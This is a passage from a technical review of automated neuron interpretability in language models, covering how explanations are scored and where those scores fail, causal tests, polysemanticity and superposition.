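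Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this rule on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's released data, which lists each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Predicting 1 on those five passages and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. But a score of 0.2 on such data doesn't prove that anyone understood which tokens activate the neuron.

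The explanations do contain information, however. When Chen gave GPT-4's explanations of these neurons to Jev, a commercial model from 2026, Jev's simulations scored 0.197. Shuffling the explanations among the neurons lowered the score to 0.017. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 came from distinguishing active passages from inactive ones, and only a small part came from ranking the tokens within a passage.

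Fuzzing has a similar weakness. Chen examined stored tests of 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations. The active passages were 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, so the middle token was nearly always marked. A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples. The language models, which had read the explanations, were right 83.8 percent of the time. The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. When the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random, the rule was still right 88.0 percent of the time. The language models showed no clear sign of using the shortcut.

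Individual scores depend heavily on which passages happen to be chosen. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from several sparse autoencoders while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. In the smaller of two models, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in simulation scores, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7 percent. The ten best-explained features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two randomly chosen sets would. Averages over many features were more stable, and rewording an explanation barely changed its simulation score.

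These experiments used dictionary features, but neurons are scored by the same procedure, so an average over 100 neurons, like the one used in the comparison with the human annotator, is more reliable than a single neuron's score of 0.86. A fair comparison between neurons and dictionary features requires the same corpus, explainer, simulator and sampling method for both.

### Several explanations for one neuron

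A single phrase can't adequately describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several language-model agents. The first writes a long explanation that keeps every plausible pattern in the top-activating passages. A second breaks it into simple conditions, and a third groups the similar ones. The last agent rewrites the explanation for each group up to five times, each time using feedback on how well the earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

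They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the scores in every layer they tested, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen. In layer 5 of Llama, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

These gains show that feedback from real activations helps, as the revisions by Bills and colleagues had already suggested. Whether splitting the explanation helps remains untested, because the version without rewriting split it in the same way. The number of meanings also depends on the method. An agent told to keep every plausible pattern will find more meanings, and the grouping step determines which ones count as the same.

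### Explainers that run their own experiments

An explainer that only reads collected passages can't establish which of their shared features activates the neuron. If the passages that activate a neuron most strongly all contain "don't stop", they don't show whether "stop" alone would be enough. An experimenter could test this by running the model on "please stop" and "bus stop" and measuring the neuron's activation.

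Atkinson and Feucht describe an early method for explaining units and scoring the explanations without a simulator. A language model summarizes the short phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is the unit's average activation on this text minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. In a test on artificial units with known explanations, the method recovered 88 percent of the explanations.

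Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann led the work on MAIA, a system for image models that can choose its next experiment based on the results of the last one. It gives a language model tools for finding the images that activate a neuron most, generating new images and editing existing ones. If a neuron is active on pictures of dogs on grass, the system can generate a picture of a dog on sand or remove the dog from a picture and leave the grass. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges who compared explanations of artificial neurons clearly preferred MAIA's to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to explanations by people with the same tools.

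*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop to dictionary features in language models. The agent proposes hypotheses and by default generates 24 test texts, including some that should activate the feature, some that shouldn't, borderline cases, and cases meant to break the hypothesis. It measures the real activations and refines the hypothesis, with a target of 80 percent correct predictions. Twenty correct predictions out of 24 meet this target, but with so few tests the margin of error is wide. By default, the same language model writes both the hypotheses and the tests, so it may leave the same trigger, such as "won't stop", out of both.

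Other agents intervene on the model itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the agent studies components such as attention heads. Its instructions require patching experiments, in which it replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. After each result, it must list two to five hypotheses that could explain it and design an experiment to decide between them. The agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explain the parts of circuits. They must state the result they expect before they run an intervention, much as Hu and colleagues advise human researchers to do.

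*ADAG* (2026), also a system for circuits, addresses the gap that OpenAI illustrated with the neuron active on periods. It uses one explainer for the text that activates a neuron and another for the continuations the neuron promotes or suppresses. The second explainer receives these continuations with scores from −10 to 10. The state-capital neuron that Arora and colleagues steered in Llama needs both kinds of explanation.

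## Whether the explanations are true

Researchers can test an explanation such as "days of the week" only after deciding exactly what it means. Jing Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret it in two ways. As a claim about inputs, it means the neuron is active on all strings that refer to a day of the week and on no others. As a claim about causes, it means the model's answer depends on the day through this neuron, so giving the neuron the value it has for another day changes the answer to match.

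The claim about inputs fails if the neuron is inactive on "Tuesday" or active on "Philadelphia". Precision is how often the neuron is active on inputs that fit the explanation. Recall is how often the inputs that activate the neuron fit the explanation. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

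Suppose a corpus has 10,000 tokens, 100 of which name a day of the week. A neuron is active on 100 tokens, and 60 of these are days:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 60 | 40 |
| Anything else | 40 | 9,860 |

Suppose a text mentions days of the week 100 times, and a neuron activates on 60 of those mentions and on 40 other tokens. The explanation "days of the week" then has a precision and recall of 60 percent. But if the neuron is most active on days, its 20 top-activating examples may all be days, and anyone who sees only those will write "days of the week" without knowing about the 40 other tokens. Collecting more top-activating examples wouldn't uncover the 40 days on which the neuron is inactive, because such examples include only tokens that activate it.

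Adding random tokens to the test hardly helps. The explanation is wrong about 80 of the 10,000 tokens, so a random sample of 20 contains none of them about 85 percent of the time. A test on the 20 strongest and 20 random tokens would therefore usually find no mistake.

Bills and colleagues' explanation scores have the same weakness, as the feature for "stop" after "don't" showed. If an explanation wrongly includes a word that appears in one passage in 1,000, testing it on five random passages would catch the error only about 0.5 percent of the time, according to Huang and colleagues' formula.

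### Testing GPT-4's most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI counted just over 1,000. For each chosen neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. To find cases where a neuron was active on text that didn't fit its explanation, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fit. They checked the results by hand, found over 95 percent of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

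Average precision was 0.64, meaning that a neuron was inactive on about a third of the inputs that fit its explanation. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the inputs that activated a neuron did not fit its explanation. GPT-4's explanations do contain information, since their average F1 was 0.56 and explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

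The explanation score did not predict which of the 300 explanations were accurate, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Recall may also look worse than it should, because the researchers counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while GPT-4 had based its explanations on the strongest activations. A higher threshold would probably raise recall but lower precision, because more of the inputs that fit an explanation would count as inactive.

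Some of the errors are informative. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "drastic" and "major" as on "negligible" and "minor". The researchers read 100 explanations of neurons that were active on inputs outside the explanation, and found at least six in which the extra inputs included antonyms. In most cases, though, the extra inputs formed a coherent group unrelated to the explanation, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

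### Exchanging a neuron's value

To test the causal claim, Huang and colleagues used tasks that GPT-2 XL solved perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They recorded a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it while the model processed the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year, at least for this task.

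They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that appear in about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations, and built two tasks for each. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had assigned them the concept, by how well their activity tracked it in the test sentences, or at random. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped the values of groups of neurons, from the top 1 percent of the layer to all of it, between the sentences in each of 256 pairs.

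On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 had labeled with the concept changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Only those labeled with numbers did better than random. GPT-4's explanations would therefore be little help in deciding which weights to edit. Neurons whose activity tracked the concept did far better in every case, so MLP neurons can influence the answer.

This failure means that GPT-4's descriptions are a poor guide to where in the network to intervene. They may still be accurate about inputs, since GPT-4 had seen only what activates a neuron. Even under the better ranking, the effect was spread over many neurons. In the first layer, the top 20 percent, about 1,300 neurons, accounted for 80 percent of it. The researchers found no task on which exchanging one neuron's value changed the answer. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama that did change the answer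 when they scaled its activation, but its automatic description did not mention this effect.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus used to study it. They took BERT's final vector for the marker at the start of each sentence, which researchers often use to summarize the sentence, and treated its 768 coordinates as neurons. They then looked for the sentences that activated each neuron most.

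The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set would support a confident explanation of the neuron, but the three explanations would all be different.

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with randomly chosen neurons and four corpora totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators read ten sentences at a time, without knowing how they had been selected, and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 percent of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora.

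They also tried random directions, which mix all 768 coordinates, and both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes from this comparison that a convincing description does not distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction. The comparison used only 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The students who labeled neurons for Geva and colleagues also needed only three examples to count something as a pattern, so their success with every neuron is hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

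Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a random direction can look meaningful because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies at the far end in each. The annotators contributed to this impression too, since some found patterns far more often than others.

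The experiment shows that reading top-activating examples is a weak test, because random directions can pass it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that such examples support correlational but not causal explanations of a unit's activity. The final vector has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be easier to interpret than random directions. The experiment does not show that the same holds for MLP neurons.

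Some of the apparent meaning was real. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across five levels of the neuron's activation. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of the pairs in any single corpus and 1.9 percent in all four, which is small but far above chance. A description that holds in more than one corpus is therefore much better supported than one based on a single corpus.

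### Measures that miss a wrong explanation

Researchers have used many formulas to score how well an explanation matches a neuron's activity. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, collected 18 of them and asked whether each one penalizes plainly wrong explanations. For a neuron active on pets, recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat".

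Two tests check whether a measure of explanation quality is sound. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the inputs that the correct explanation covers, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the explanation covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests.

The effect is easy to calculate for a neuron that is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens:

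| Measure | Correct explanation | Too narrow (50 tokens) | Too broad (200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Overlap divided by union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely changes because the 9,800 or more tokens that are neither active nor covered dominate it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this imbalance causes most of the failures. For neurons active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels, but interpretable neurons are often active on far fewer.

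Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed only when the researchers sampled test inputs uniformly. When they instead drew half from the inputs that activated the neuron most and half at random, much as Bills and colleagues had done, adding extra labels lowered the correlation for only about 60 percent of real neurons, compared with 99.9 percent under uniform sampling. This explains how GPT-4's explanations could have scores above 0.8 but an F1 of only 0.56.

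The same pattern appeared with neurons whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. The researchers measured how reliably each formula ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. The correlation formula scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample, but uniform sampling requires many samples for neurons that are rarely active.

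### Describing a neuron by its effect on the output

*Circuit Insights* (2025) sorts automatic tests of descriptions into four kinds. Three concern only what activates a unit, and the other measures the unit's effect on the output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used that effect to write the descriptions as well as test them. One method, which takes less compute, projects a neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary and gives a language model the 50 tokens the neuron promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The other holds the neuron at a high activation on 32 random prompts and identifies the tokens whose scores change most.

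To test a description against inputs, the researchers had a language model write five sentences that should activate the neuron if the description was correct and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. To test it against outputs, they amplified the neuron while the model containing it continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random neurons. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description.

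They applied both tests to 2,560 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with margins of error of up to two points:

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Best-scoring candidate, from Choi and colleagues | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Projection onto the vocabulary | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Tokens changed by amplification | 74.0 | 43.8 |
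| Three descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33.3 |

Descriptions written from top-activating examples identified what a neuron does to the text only slightly better than guessing. Choosing the best of many candidates, as Choi and colleagues did, improved scores on the input test more than on the output test. Joining the three descriptions did about as well on each test as the method suited to that test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that combinations beat each method used alone on both tests, but for these neurons no combination did better on the output test than the projection alone. More than half of the descriptions failed the output test, whatever they were based on.

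Descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs can complement each other. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a dictionary feature that is active on "Inauguration" and "Election" and promotes "day", "week" and "year". Together, these suggest that the feature helps complete phrases such as "election year". The researchers also compared descriptions of 100 dictionary features, all of which had passed both tests. The input and output descriptions were similar in 41 percent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 percent. In the rest, one was more general than the other or each covered a different aspect.

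Output descriptions can also help researchers find activating inputs that a corpus lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" dictionary features, which had no recorded activity, and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9.1 percent of the MLP features. Most of the activated features responded to a single token after the start-of-text marker, so they may still be inactive in ordinary text.

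Both methods depend on the vocabulary and are of little use for neurons that track position or adjust the model's confidence. A description that covers only one of a neuron's several meanings can also easily pass the input test, because the test never samples the others. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in all tests that rely on text generated from the description.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

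Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron five descriptions instead of one. They collect 1,000 passages from across the top percentile of the neuron's activations, not just the peak, and sort them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes each cluster from the 20 passages in it that activate the neuron most. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly monosemantic received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and the articles "a" and "an".

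A description's score is how often the neuron was more active on a text written to fit it than on an ordinary text. A language model wrote the fitting texts. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's single explanation.

That comparison uses the best of five descriptions from the new method but only one from GPT-4. The average over all five was 0.65, almost the same as GPT-4's result. When Kopf and colleagues assigned descriptions to neurons at random, the best of five still scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52, so the best description's 0.85 should be compared with 0.65, and the average of 0.65 with 0.52. The descriptions capture something about their neurons, but a typical one is no more accurate than GPT-4's.

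Five descriptions should together cover more of what activates the neuron than one would, but the scores don't measure this. Scores of this type failed the missing labels test, so an explanation that is too narrow scores only slightly lower. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) includes a test that comes closer to measuring coverage. A judge reads a text that activates the neuron and picks the matching description out of five, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

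The method also produces five descriptions for a neuron with only one meaning. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five are and treat a neuron with near-identical descriptions as monosemantic. Their ratings agreed well with a human's, but that human was one of the paper's authors and rated only six cases.

They also found higher scores for neurons than for dictionary features. The best description averaged 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for those in Llama, compared with 0.57 for dictionary features in GPT-2 small and 0.54 for those in Gemma. But the models differ, and the dictionary features came from the residual stream rather than from MLP layers, so these results don't show that the choice of unit caused the gap.

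### Whether ordinary language is too vague

Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is suited to explaining neurons. One of GPT-4's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. Another mentions "pizza and related food items", which could mean ingredients, Italian dishes or both. More than 30 percent of the explanations contain the words "related to". People can clear up such ambiguities in conversation, but someone reading 300,000 stored explanations can't ask what each one means. Huang and colleagues would prefer a language with fixed rules of interpretation, such as a programming language.

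But vagueness accounts for little of the error they measured, because they had removed the ambiguous sentences. A program that checks for the seven names of the days would be precise but just as wrong about the neuron that responds only when "on" comes before the day. Readers can also apply a vague phrase consistently. Chen had a language model rate how strongly each token fits an explanation, on a scale with steps such as "a mild connection". Repeated ratings of the same inputs had a correlation of over 0.99 with the original ones. This shows that one model is consistent, but not that it applies the phrase as a person would.

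The best defense of vague explanations is that an experimenter needs only a starting point. Huang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's explanations can help researchers explore hypotheses. Agents that run their own experiments already treat explanations as starting points. In *SAGE* (2025), a reviewer model accepts, rejects or refines each explanation of a dictionary feature after it has been tested. If several different explanations do about equally well, the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports all of them and marks the feature as polysemantic.

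This defense works for a researcher who is studying a few neurons and will run follow-up tests. The description "days of the week" was wrong about many inputs, but it suggested which sentences to try, and those revealed the role of "on". The defense does not work for someone who searches a database of descriptions for every neuron that concerns a topic and then edits or monitors those neurons. At a recall of 0.50, half of what activates a neuron falls outside its description, so the search will miss neurons that matter, and testing the ones it finds will not reveal the others.

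## Why one neuron responds to several unrelated things

When Huang and colleagues looked at the inputs that GPT-4's explanations had missed, they mostly found a second coherent group, unrelated to the inputs the explanations described. A neuron that responds to unrelated groups of inputs is called polysemantic. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, trace the observation to a 2016 study of image networks and credit Olah and colleagues with making it widely known in 2017. One of Olah's examples was a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Olah's team already suspected that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

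### Mixed, broad or spread out

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. If it responds to knives, forks and spoons, they call it faceted, because all three are cutlery. They admit that the distinction is subjective, since nobody has defined what makes two things related.

A model can also represent one feature, meaning one nameable property of the input, through several neurons, but this does not prove that any of them is polysemantic. If no single neuron identifies athletes but five together do, each of the five may still respond to only one thing, such as a particular sport.

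Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) is active on many unrelated word sequences, including the second word of "prime factors" and "International Coven" (the start of "International Covenant"). Yet in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 top-activating examples were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have labeled it a neuron for a German word.

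### Two features on one neuron

Elhage and colleagues examined one possible cause, superposition, in networks small enough to understand completely. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes the many researchers who treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. A few observations of one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but showing superposition requires evidence that a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

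The toy model receives a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger weight on more important features.

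In the smallest case, two features share one neuron. Let W be [1, −1] and b be zero. The neuron's value is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the model restores the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Neuron h | Restored feature 1 | Restored feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model recovers both features exactly unless both are active, when they cancel and it recovers neither. If each is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000. A model that uses the neuron only for feature 1 and always outputs zero for feature 2 is wrong on one input in 100. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the general result for features that are either 0 or 1. If each is active with probability p, sharing the neuron has an expected squared error of 2p²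 and using it for one feature has an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

Without the ReLU at the output, the best possible readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network has stored and can recover using the ReLU.

Because this neuron has to take negative values, it resembles a gated neuron more than a ReLU neuron.

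### What happens as features grow rarer

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to store five features of varying importance in only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

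In the pentagon, the constants b can remove interference between neighboring features. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only one feature is active, with a value of 1. Then WᵀWx is 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbors and about −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to 0. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 also removes the neighbors' false values, but lowers the active feature's output to 0.69. Training has to balance the benefit of storing another feature against this kind of interference, which rare features cause less often.

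The two stored numbers in this model aren't neurons in the strict sense, since no nonlinearity acts on them. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. For each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share | Features on the shared neurons |
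|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 50 percent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 percent | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 percent | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 8 percent | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 percent or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. In the middle rows, some neurons have one meaning and others have several, and the most important features keep their own neurons the longest.

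*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of a dimension each feature receives. In the example with weights 1 and −1, each feature receives half. In the paper's model, too, the most important features get a whole dimension and the least important get none. Features in between share dimensions, but only if their values are spiky enough to have a kurtosis above 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. A feature that is 1 or −1 on 1 percent of inputs and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 100.

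A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with m.

### Word pairs and French text

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 features, they trained probes that could use at most k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. A single-neuron probe will work if one neuron is enough to identify the feature, but accuracy will rise with k if the feature depends on a combination of neurons.

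In the early layers, they studied 21 word pairs, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. The probes had to distinguish each pair from other pairs that contained one of the two words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, as neuron 111 did.

Adding the activations of several such neurons solves the problem. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 3 on "social security", while any other phrase activates only one of them, at up to 5. No single neuron identifies the phrase, but the sum is 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for everything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations they observed. Word pairs are well suited to sharing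 neurons because only one pair can end at a given token. Two pairs are therefore never active at once, which is the only case in which the shared neuron in the toy example fails.

Some single neurons in the middle layers respond to the kind of text the model is processing. One is active on French, and another is active on the word "return" only in Go code. In the smallest model tested, which has about 12,000 neurons, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 percent. The larger model may have other neurons with the same function, or it may divide French among more specific ones.

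Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these neurons have only one meaning. The French neuron is also active on French names in non-French text, and a rare second meaning could be missing from any sample. One neuron's activity predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of that activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score.

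### The argument against the neuron

These findings support an argument that led many researchers to stop using neurons as their unit of analysis. Language models use superposition to represent more features than they have neurons, so most of their neurons mix several features. A sparse dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons can recover the features, so the dictionary entry is the right unit of analysis.

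Language models plausibly have more features than neurons, but nobody has counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and that detecting a name made of several tokens takes a nonlinearity. But a model doesn't always need a separate feature for each thing it represents. A model with neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" can represent a living female soccer player by activating all three, and 20 such yes-or-no neurons can distinguish over a million combinations without superposition. The size of a trained dictionary doesn't show how many features a model has, because researchers choose that size in advance.

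The count also depends on what qualifies as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and preferred to call a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also means judging real neurons against those of a hypothetical larger network, a standard they don't meet.

### Storing features and computing them

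The toy model shows only that a network can use superposition to store more features than it has neurons. MLP neurons also compute new features, such as "the previous word was *social* and this one is *security*", which is harder than storing features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that m dimensions can store grows exponentially with m. But a fixed-depth network with m neurons that must compute any given list of features of the form "A and B" can handle at most roughly m² divided by the logarithm of m of them. Doubling m thus squares the number of features that can be stored but only about quadruples the limit on how many can be computed. That limit is still far above m, and Adler and Shavit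 constructed networks that come close to it. The limit applies to designs that must work for every possible list, so a network specialized for one list may need fewer neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap between storage and computation that models face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

Hänni and colleagues constructed a network in which each neuron helps detect many pairs of inputs instead of standing for one particular pair. Each neuron adds up a random selection of yes-or-no inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both input A and input B indicates whether both are on. Other inputs activate some of these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if few inputs are on at once.

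Training doesn't necessarily produce such networks, even though they exist. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) attributed the advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed a little of the other features into each target value. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

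Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained a network without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. This is because large errors count for more under higher powers. Dropping 50 features with an error of 1 each adds up to a loss of 50 under either rule. An error of 0.8 on each of 100 features adds up to 64 with squares but only 41 with fourth powers.

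They also tested whether the network relies on this shared code. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to a second feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. So training can produce computation in superposition, but in this task whether it did depended on how the loss treats errors. Language models train on a different loss, and these experiments don't show which solution it favors.

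The best evidence for superposition in trained language models is still combinations such as the three neurons for "social security". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that even a layer with suitable random weights lets every pair of inputs be read from its neurons, so being able to read a word pair from a model's neurons doesn't prove that the model learned to detect it. But in a random layer, an accurate reading takes many neurons, not three. Gurnee and colleagues also found that single neurons identified word pairs better than random directions did, so training had shaped the neurons for something like this task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

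### Whether most neurons mix features

If features far outnumber neurons and each activates at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to several. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls this the pigeonhole principle. The principle constrains only the average number of features per neuron, so most neurons could still respond to just one. For example, if 100 neurons represent 1,000 features, 60 neurons could have one feature each while the other 40 share the remaining 940. The toy networks with five neurons divided features unevenly like this when the features were of intermediate rarity, and the French neurons suggest that language models may do so too.

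A neuron can also respond to several features when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) showed this in small networks. The random starting weights sometimes make the same neuron the best match for two features. Training then strengthens both connections, for example because a penalty on activity favors using few neurons or because the neurons are noisy. Such coincidences are common. If 100 features each start on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons have no feature.

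This kind of sharing does not raise the training loss as long as the two features never occur together. If they do, training favors separating them, so the effect may be weaker in realistic data. No one knows how much of the mixing in language models arises this way. The amount matters because a model could lose its accidental mixing without losing any features, whereas removing superposition would require representing fewer features or adding neurons.

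Some neurons also look polysemantic because words are ambiguous. A neuron that is active on both a "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river may be responding to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. In every model, activations for one word in two senses were more similar than those for two words with the same meaning. In the largest model, average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

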